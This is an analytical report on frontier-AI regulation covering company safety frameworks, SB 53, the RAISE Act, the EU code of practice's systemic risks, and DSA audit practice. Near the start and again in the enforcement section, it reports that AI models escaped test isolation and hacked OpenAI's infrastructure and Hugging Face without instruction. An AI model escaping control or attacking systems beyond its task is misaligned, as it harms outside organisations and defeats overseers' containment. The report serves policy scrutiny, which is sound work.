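The most serious objection to the claim that developers can test before release is that a test can itself do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber evaluations, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

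OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Testing a dangerous model safely therefore requires a fairly good idea beforehand of what it can do, which is what the test is supposed to show. OpenAI has since required monitoring of its more capable models during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed.

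Test results may also be too low or hard to interpret. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

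In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber. The company paused about two weeks of training aimed at release, put its largest training run on hold and began rewriting the framework. Version 2 had anticipated an update before any model reached Critical, and the critique of that version had already noted that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to such a model. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported the model's release in early September. In December, the UK AI Security Institute referred to Critical as OpenAI's cyber rating for Astra.

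The threshold prompted OpenAI to slow down before releasing the model publicly. But the company already had a model that might qualify as Critical while it was still working out what that level should require.

### The two American laws

GovAI credits the companies' frameworks with serving as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct:

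- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

California's threshold of fifty victims is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a risk can be catastrophic under California's definition without being severe enough for OpenAI's list. California's "single incident" requirement still excludes gradual harms and those that affect people one at a time. Anthropic keeps its own definition of "catastrophic risk" and addresses California's in a separate document, so an assessor has to know which definition applies.

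The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, including its threshold of 50 people. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

Neither law, as enacted, requires an outside audit. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but lets them decide how much to do so. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer will not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

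## The EU code for general-purpose AI, which uses both kinds of category

California and New York define a catastrophe by casualties and dollar losses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead gives developers two lists, one of harms and one of dangerous things that models may do or help people do. Developers must always assess everything on the second list, but they have some freedom to leave out harms on the first.

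Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, as the AI Act defines the term. Signing the code is voluntary. A provider can show compliance with Article 55 of the Act by following this chapter, but otherwise has to show it some other way.

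### The two lists

Appendix 1.1 of the chapter lists the harms. In the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, it names five types of risk, which concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society in general. Most of these resemble something in Article 34 of the DSA, and most of the examples that follow are even closer to it, including freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, public mental health, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. A few examples have no obvious counterpart in the DSA, such as major accidents, concentration of power and "non-human welfare".

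Appendix 1.4 contains the four specified systemic risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain or much more damaging.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
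- *Harmful manipulation*: a model enables someone to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

For each of these four, a developer has to define "tiers", which work like the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. A signatory therefore needs a cyber tier for EU purposes even if its own policy, like Anthropic's, has no cyber threshold.

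### How a harm gets into an assessment

Suppose employers across the EU use products built on one model to rank job applicants, and the model ranks people with foreign-sounding names lower. Non-discrimination is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, but discrimination is not a specified risk. Measure 2.1 of the chapter sets out what the developer has to do:

1. *Compile a list* of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. The developer must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1 and take account of research, serious incidents, near misses and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.) Discrimination ought to make this list.
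2. *Analyse the nature and sources* of each risk. The possible sources in Appendix 1.3 include "discriminatory bias" and the number of people who use the model. On the nature of the risk, Appendix 1.2 treats as essential the three conditions in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, including the one that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Other characteristics count in a risk's favour without being essential, such as speed and difficulty of reversal.
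3. *Decide*, from that analysis, whether the risk is systemic.

If the developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it has to do much the same work as for a cyber attack: write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The only concession is that the developer may use other criteria where capability tiers don't suit the risk. That seems right for bias, because a model doesn't need to reach a certain level of skill to be biased.

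If the developer decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, it does not have to do any of this work. Developers cannot make that decision about a specified risk, so one that believes its model is very poor at hacking must still assess cyber offence. Hacker and colleagues call the result a "fundamental rights gap". They accept that Measure 2.1 allows discrimination to be included, but doubt that developers and the AI Office will use it that way in practice, given the focus on the four specified risks.

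The code partly covers this gap by requiring signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. An official could therefore ask why a developer dropped discrimination at the third step. The public gets less information, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

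A harm can also come back into scope after it has occurred. Signatories must report serious incidents involving their models, including infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. They have 15 days to make the first report of such an infringement, compared with five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and they must consider past incidents when they next compile their list. This works better for harms that victims are likely to discover. A company usually finds out eventually that it has suffered a cyber attack, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the software ranked everyone else.

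### How the drafters treated discrimination

Large-scale discrimination was originally on the stronger list. The first draft of the code, from November 2024, included a classification of systemic risks that signatories had to use as the basis for their assessments. The law firm A&O Shearman listed these risks as cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; large-scale persuasion and disinformation; and large-scale discrimination. Another law firm, DLA Piper, also mentioned the automated use of models for AI research, and noted that the draft left room for further risks, such as those to public health.

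Two more drafts followed. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second. The third draft, published in March 2025, committed signatories to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need further work. In the final text, discrimination appears only among the examples of harm and the possible sources of risk, and none of the specified risks includes it. Automated AI research is no longer listed separately either, but developers still have to consider it because the final definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models.

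According to Hacker and colleagues, some negotiators wanted the chapter to concentrate on extreme risks to society or to human existence, while others wanted equal concern for risks such as those to fundamental rights, which are more likely to happen now and to affect many vulnerable people. The worry about this broader approach was that it would create more uncertainty for developers and make their costs harder to calculate. Hacker and colleagues call the final text a compromise, but they clearly think it favored the camp focused on extreme risks. They think large-scale discrimination and false information could threaten democratic institutions and people's well-being about as much as the specified risks do.

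The experts who chaired the drafting were happier with the result. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but admitted to difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". They had written it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They also urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The statement doesn't mention discrimination, but that limit would exclude any harm that older models cause just as readily.

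Meta objected even to the final code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

Cost is not a very convincing reason to treat discrimination differently. Loss of control stayed on the list even though nobody can say with any confidence what assessing it will cost, and researchers have at least measured bias for years. The legal argument is stronger, because the code can't make something a systemic risk if the Act's definition excludes it.

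### What "specific to" means in Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm, for example to health or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale.

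The difficult words are "specific to". Hacker and colleagues set out three ways of reading them, which are easier to follow with names attached.

On the *category reading*, a whole kind of risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. Hardly any kind meets this test, because older models can also give some help with cyber attacks, disinformation or biological weapons. This reading could therefore exclude the risks that the drafters had in mind.

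On the *level reading*, a kind of risk may exist in older models, but it must be significantly greater in the most advanced ones. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and one simple way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would cost €10 billion, and an advanced model adds 1 percentage point. The expected damage is 0.0001 × €10 billion = €1 million a year from the older model and 0.01 × €10 billion = €100 million a year from the advanced one. This hundredfold difference makes the risk specific to advanced models. Now suppose that bias in hiring software does €500 million of damage a year whichever model the software uses. That is five times the expected damage from the advanced model's attacks, but the risk doesn't qualify on this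 reading because it is no greater with advanced models.

On the *presence reading*, a risk can be systemic if the most advanced models have the capability behind it, even if other models have it too. Writing text and generating images would qualify, so false statements and large-scale discrimination could both be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the level reading prevails because it fits the Act's definition of risk and recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. They also point out that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough, as the presence reading implies. They add that the AI Office's guidelines treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, and that the code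 describes capabilities narrowly.

The last point is the weakest. The code's list of capabilities begins with hacking and weapons, but it also includes handling text, images, audio and video, and capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. A voluntary code or a set of guidelines also cannot settle what the Act means. Even so, the argument from Article 51 is hard to rebut, and a developer's lawyers would probably use the level reading.

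The table applies each reading to some familiar cases. The entries for discrimination and false statements on the level reading follow Hacker and colleagues.

| | Help with a biological weapon | Large-scale discrimination | False statements, such as a wrong voting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category reading | Probably excluded, since older models can give some help | Excluded | Excluded |
| Level reading | Included if advanced models help much more | Included, though the evidence is mixed | Included only if advanced models make errors more harmful |
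| Presence reading | Included | Included | Included |

The evidence on whether discrimination gets worse as models improve is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to grow with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. Hacker and colleagues add that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so any bias does more damage. This second argument is weaker, because reach in Article 3(65) is a way of showing an impact on the market, and it is not obvious that a model's popularity makes a risk specific to its *capabilities*.

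Models tend to make fewer false statements as they improve. On the level reading, the wrong voting date therefore drops out of the definition as models advance, even if more people are seeing it. The counterargument is that an advanced model may state a falsehood more persuasively and attach sources that look real, so more people act on it. Hacker and colleagues think this argument brings few false statements within the definition, at best.

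The code has a similar tension over fake nude pictures. Appendix 1.1 lists them among the examples that developers must draw on, but older image generators can make them too, so the developer of an advanced model could argue that the risk isn't specific to that model. EU lawmakers have dealt with this harm separately, through a ban that doesn't depend on how advanced the model is. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

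Hacker and colleagues have two further complaints about the definition. First, as the frontier moves, a model can lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even though people still use the old model as before and it is just as dangerous. Second, the definition requires an impact on the EU market, which is a poor fit for harms to dignity or democracy. They would read "market" broadly, as something that fundamental rights help to constitute. The market requirement may not matter much for discrimination, since bias in hiring and lending also has clear economic costs.

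### The case for a narrow duty

The best defence of the short list is that a regulator can check fairly quickly whether a developer has a measurable tier for cyber offence, whether it tested the model against that tier and what it did about the result. A company could much more easily satisfy a duty to assess every risk to society with a long document that commits it to nothing. The DSA assessments, which use incompatible scales, give some idea of what such a duty might produce.

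The Commission also has few people for the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. If 5 to 15 companies have to comply, as the drafting chairs assumed, the unit has between two and seven people per company. The chairs had asked for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

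Hacker and colleagues agree that lawmakers may have good reasons to limit the duty, such as sparing small companies, drawing a clear line or spending scarce resources on the most likely sources of danger. But they argue that these reasons justify limiting which companies must comply and don't show that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. They think the Act should state separately which companies must comply and which risks are systemic.

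This answer is right but incomplete, since every extra risk on the list also means more scenarios and tests, and usually more work for the outside evaluators the code requires. The shortage of staff is a fair reason to begin with four risks, but not to let developers drop the others without saying so. The AI Office could ask each signatory for the record of its third step under Measure 2.1, which would take far fewer people than evaluating a model for bias.

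The Commission may not take the narrowest view. When it announced the start of enforcement, it named the four specified risks as examples of large-scale harm that developers must address, and added a fifth, "threats to fundamental rights". An announcement doesn't amend the code, but the Commission would find it awkward to argue later that such threats lie outside Article 55. Another defence of the short list is that other laws protect these rights, and recital 118 of the AI Act does partly rely on the DSA for models built into designated services.

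### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not among them. The list doesn't show which signatories the Safety and Security chapter binds in practice. Some make no models with systemic risk, and according to the Commission's FAQ, such providers may choose whether to sign that chapter.

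Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Its chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexual images of people on X without their consent, a case that Hacker and colleagues cite repeatedly. By signing, xAI promised to consider this kind of harm when it compiles its list of risks, but the code lets xAI decide whether the risk is systemic.

### What the Commission can enforce

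The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, restrict models and fine developers. In extreme cases it can also withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed out in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

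*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission deeper access to models than most outside researchers can get. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint independent experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

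In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond.

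So far the Commission has mostly requested information from providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said its requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). These subjects relate much more closely to cyber offence and loss of control than to discrimination. Borak (2026) had predicted in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office would begin with safety and security.

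The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their models broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers. Bloomberg's sources said formal proceedings could open in December or January.

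Legal experts doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. The code is clearer than the Act on this point, since signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission enforces the Act, and a voluntary code can't extend it to conduct that the Act exempts.

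## What evidence auditors ask for under the Digital Services Act

Developers who follow the EU's code largely test their own models and report the results to the European Commission. A service designated under the Digital Services Act must instead pay an outside auditor, and the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out what that auditor examines. For example, hate speech on a large video platform falls under point (a) of Article 34 of the Act, the spread of illegal content, and an auditor can at least try to count it.

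### From the company's controls to the auditor's criteria

Article 5 requires the company to give the auditor a first batch of material before the auditor carries out any procedure. The most important part describes the company's *internal controls*, the measures it uses to monitor and ensure its compliance. For hate speech, one control might be a weekly check in which senior moderators review a few hundred decisions by junior ones. The company must supply all present and past measurements from its controls, along with the benchmarks it compares them with, and explain who makes decisions and how its algorithms work together. The auditor can then ask for anything else the audit needs, including personal data, interviews with engineers, use of testing environments and the records of contractors who moderate content.

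Article 9 requires the auditor to analyse the *audit risk*, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about an obligation. *Inherent risk* comes from the service and the obligation themselves, and is high for a platform where anyone can upload video in dozens of languages. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct an error in the information it gives the auditor. *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor misses that error.

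Financial auditors often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get the overall risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 50%. An auditor who wants an overall risk of 4% can accept a detection risk of 10%, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the controls don't work at all, control risk rises to 100% and detection risk has to fall to 5%, so the auditor needs a bigger sample or better tests.

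The Regulation does not require auditors to rate risk numerically. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of X by the accounting firm BDO, uses only "low", "medium" and "high". It rates X's system for reporting illegal content as high for inherent risk and medium for control risk and detection risk.

Article 10 bases the audit criteria partly on the company's own benchmarks, and Facebook's example shows how much this can matter. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that Facebook's definition of "frequently" started at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour geographic block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to offenders. If an auditor adopts that benchmark, someone could post illegal hate speech six times every year and Facebook would still pass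 on this point.

Holznagel argues that a company's benchmarks should supply only the measurements, and that the auditor has to decide what the law means. Otherwise the auditor is checking compliance with the company's own interpretation of the DSA. The Regulation is ambiguous on this point because it has auditors define the criteria "on the basis of" information that includes those benchmarks. The audit firms have taken a narrow view of their role. EY's agreement with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements.

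### When the auditor has to run tests

In the Regulation, a *test* is a measurement, experiment or other check. A *substantive analytical procedure* means assessing information to infer whether the company complies, for example by studying the logs of its moderation system. Article 10(5) sets a minimum for every audit:

- tests and analysis of the internal controls for each obligation
- analysis of whether the company complies with each obligation, including where algorithms are involved
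- tests of compliance, including tests of algorithms, where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary

For hate speech, the auditor must therefore test whether the weekly reviews of moderators' decisions are reliable. But the auditor does not have to run trial videos through the detection software, or set up dummy accounts to see what the recommender system shows them, unless one of the conditions in the last item applies. Articles 13 and 14 repeat these conditions for risk assessments and countermeasures.

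The recitals go further than Article 10 but do not override it. Recital 30 states that methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests", and suggests simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make the system fail. Recital 25, which discusses chat functions built on large language models, advises auditors to assess the company's controls first and to combine several methods, particularly where the controls are weak.

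Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's professional judgement, from outside sources such as the European Board for Digital Services, or from events during the audit, such as a crisis. This arrangement is weak because an auditor who finds the company's documents convincing has less reason to run the tests that might contradict them. Holznagel finds it hard to see how an auditor could have no doubts about recommender systems after so much research, journalism and whistleblowing. The conditions are only a minimum, so an auditor may test an algorithm even when they are not met.

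### What a random sample can show

Under Article 12, the auditor must choose a representative sample without interference from the company and justify the choice in the report. The article does not fix a sample size. Where appropriate, the sample should take account of personalisation, changes to the service during the year, and groups such as minors and minorities.

Suppose the auditor wants to know what share of the platform's videos contain illegal hate speech. The auditor expects a rate of about 0.1%, or one in a thousand, and wants an estimate within 0.02 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of videos is

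n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected rate, E is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002², or about 96,000 videos, of which about 96 should contain hate speech.

A very large platform could review a sample of about 96,000 videos, but the reviewers would have to be extremely accurate. If the sample contained 96 harmful videos and reviewers wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the harmless ones, they would add about 96 false cases and double the measured rate.

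Dividing the sample by language also makes the estimates less precise. The EU has 24 official languages, so an equal split gives each language 4,000 videos, about four of which contain hate speech. The margin of error for a single language is then roughly 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Matching the full sample's precision in every language would take about 2.3 million videos.

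Live broadcasts of terrorist attacks belong to the same legal category. If they make up one in ten million videos, the sample of 96,000 videos would miss them about 99% of the time ((1 − 0.0000001)^96,000 ≈ 0.99), although a single broadcast could do enormous harm.

If a random sample of n items contains no cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

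If an auditor finds no broadcasts of attacks in a sample of 96,000 videos, the upper limit on their rate is 3/96,000, or one in 32,000. On a platform that receives a billion videos a year, that result is compatible with up to about 31,000 such broadcasts a year. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the auditor would need a sample of 30 million videos with no cases.

Random sampling therefore works for common harms but is nearly useless for very rare ones. For rare harms, an auditor would do better to check whether the software detects test videos, how quickly staff respond to an alert, and what happened in past cases. Testing the software counts as testing an algorithm, so it is compulsory only under the conditions in Article 10. BDO similarly warns in its audit of X that risk assessments rely on known risks and may not account for unprecedented events.

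### Examining the risk assessment and countermeasures

Articles 13 and 14 of the Regulation set out how the auditor examines a company's risk assessment and countermeasures. The left column of the table comes from the European Commission's text, and the right column gives examples of what an auditor might request about hate speech.

| What the auditor examines | Possible evidence on hate speech |
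|---|---|
| How the company identified the risk, including regional and linguistic differences | The full risk assessment with its confidential parts; user reports and removals by language |
| How it assessed probability and severity | The scoring rules, the data behind each score and any research used |
| How the service's design influences the risk | Logs and documentation of the recommender system; engineers' answers |
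| Whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected | Records of consultations with organisations representing minorities |
| Which countermeasures it considered, including those it did not adopt | Internal decisions and the reasons for them |
| Whether the countermeasures are effective | Measurements before and after each change |

The auditor also looks at how the compliance officers did their jobs and how senior management took part in decisions about risk. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The auditor may also use other platforms' reports and published work by independent researchers, which could reveal a risk the company never wrote down.

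The before-and-after comparison is the closest the Regulation comes to requiring evidence of whether people are safer. Suppose hate speech falls from 0.12% to 0.08% of videos after the platform changes its detection software. With samples of 96,000 videos before and after, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.03 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. But something other than the software could, such as a bitter election campaign ending in the same month. Comparing users who had the new software with similar users who did not would account for such causes, but the Regulation doesn't require it.

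Holznagel points out that the Regulation requires auditors to make substantive judgements about whether the company identified risks diligently and whether its countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. However, many of the detailed provisions concern *how* the company did something, so they are easy to read as instructions to check procedure.

### The first 19 audits

The first audit reports appeared at the end of 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 72% of conclusions across all obligations were positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative.

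Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews how all 19 reports treat Articles 34 and 35. The auditors mostly checked procedure: whether the company had a documented process, whether it had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received *disclaimers of opinion*, meaning the auditor declined to reach a conclusion. Only X received negative conclusions on these articles.

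In at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. They didn't say that any particular feature should have had one, which would have meant deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

Holznagel found little sign of ambitious testing. EY wrote that it checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and seeing that an automatic confirmation followed. One submission can show that the function exists, but not how often it fails. Under an earlier German law on social networks, by contrast, testers sent platforms a substantial number of reports and watched what happened.

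Holznagel's other example concerns the DSA's requirement that Facebook offer users an option without recommendations based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that the setting doesn't last. EY's audit didn't mention the problem, although a tester could have noticed it by choosing the option and coming back later.

Albert adds that the reports describe their methods and evidence so vaguely that researchers struggled to work out what the auditors had done. Readers therefore can't tell whether a favourable conclusion rests on a thorough test or on one interview.

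### EY on YouTube, and FTI on X

EY, which audited YouTube, and FTI Consulting, which audited X, read the same rules differently. According to Holznagel, EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk. It is unclear whether EY questioned those criteria or made its own judgement about the risks of YouTube's design.

EY looked at the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that its main parameters matched YouTube's public description. But EY also stated that it gave no assurance of any kind on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithms. It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel regards these potential flaws in algorithms as a reason for auditors to examine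 them more closely.

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) lists former regulators and a machine-learning specialist among its team. Some of its findings came from using X. For example, FTI found that X's tool for reporting illegal content worked worldwide, although X had stated that it worked only in the EU. This difference was not a breach. FTI also reported that once X had judged a post illegal in one EU country, it didn't check whether the post was illegal in others. FTI said it could not gather enough evidence to decide whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively.

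FTI reached negative conclusions on X's duties to examine how its design affects risk and to reduce risk. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it.

FTI also criticised how X treated its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which the company leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a countermeasure. FTI thought X should also have assessed whether leaving the posts up increased the risk.

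YouTube may simply comply better than X, as Holznagel accepts, so the contrast doesn't prove that EY was too lenient. FTI's main complaint was that X had not produced proper assessments, so even the toughest of the first audits gave little direct evidence of how much harm the service did. Albert warns that audits of this kind may entrench checks on documents and controls at the expense of substance. Even so, FTI's approach was more useful to a regulator than EY's, because it identified specific things that X had not examined.

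### X replaces its auditor

A company must respond to its auditor's recommendations in an *audit implementation report*, and it can refuse a recommendation if it gives a reason. In X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), the company said it had repaired a faulty route to its contact forms, but it refused to adopt processes for enforcing its rules consistently on all accounts, including those with many followers. X argued that context matters and that posts from large accounts need priority because they spread further.

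X also refused FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35, according to Albert. X cited the Commission's ongoing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

For the second audit, X replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 services from the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The law allows such changes, and some other EU rules require them periodically to protect independence, but Albert finds X's choice conspicuous. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms whose guidance discourages conclusions on matters under investigation, so X could expect BDO not to repeat FTI's criticisms.

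BDO's report covers 75 requirements. BDO reached positive conclusions on 51 of them, some with comments. It reached no conclusion on ten because the Commission was investigating X, and these included the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. BDO's overall opinion was "Negative (Qualified)", but it said the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without these ten gaps.

For the remaining 14 requirements, X reported no relevant events during the audited period of about ten months, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes, not how they worked in practice. One of these requirements was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

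BDO also reached a positive conclusion on X's commitments under the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech. The Delegated Regulation requires auditors to measure the performance indicators agreed in such a code and check whether the reported data is accurate. In describing its procedures, BDO says only that indicators and other information on moderation existed and that X had documented them. The description doesn't include a rate of hate speech or a sample of posts.

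X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) dates the audit to 1 September 2025. Three months later, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its public ad archive, one of the subjects on which BDO had reached no conclusion.

### Should auditors judge what the Commission is investigating?

EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. EY explained that it could not obtain enough evidence of its own to form an opinion because the Commission's investigations might produce significant evidence against the company. BDO made a similar argument about X, adding that it could not design suitable procedures because it had not received documents explaining the Commission's reasons or criteria.

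The firms can also point to Article 8(8) of the Delegated Regulation, which requires auditors who cannot reach reasonable assurance to explain why. Albert suspects the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel rejects the practice. The DSA's article on audits contains no exception for matters under investigation, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. If some evidence is confidential, the company can redact it in the published report, but the auditor still has to carry out the audit. Holznagel also thinks an investigation's opening should count as an outside sign of trouble, which would give the auditor reasonable doubts and make tests compulsory.

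Holznagel has the better argument. The Commission might hold evidence that EY has not seen about any obligation, including those it has not formally started to investigate, so EY's reasoning would undermine every conclusion in the audit. That reasoning also removes independent scrutiny where it is most needed, until the investigation and any appeals end.

The firms are right that Articles 34 and 35 are vague, and a confident verdict on an unsettled legal question could mislead people. But an auditor could still run the tests and publish the results without giving a verdict. BDO instead said it had been unable to test these obligations at all. FTI protected itself more simply, by stating that its audit did not prejudge any EU proceedings.

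### The 2025 round

The second round covered 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, which requires only one negative conclusion. The pornographic site Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The marketplace Temu, which the Commission later found had failed to assess its risks diligently, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

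KPMG, which audits some of these services, counted the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. The last row adds up to 99%, presumably because of rounding.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Examine how design affects them, 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep supporting documents, 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
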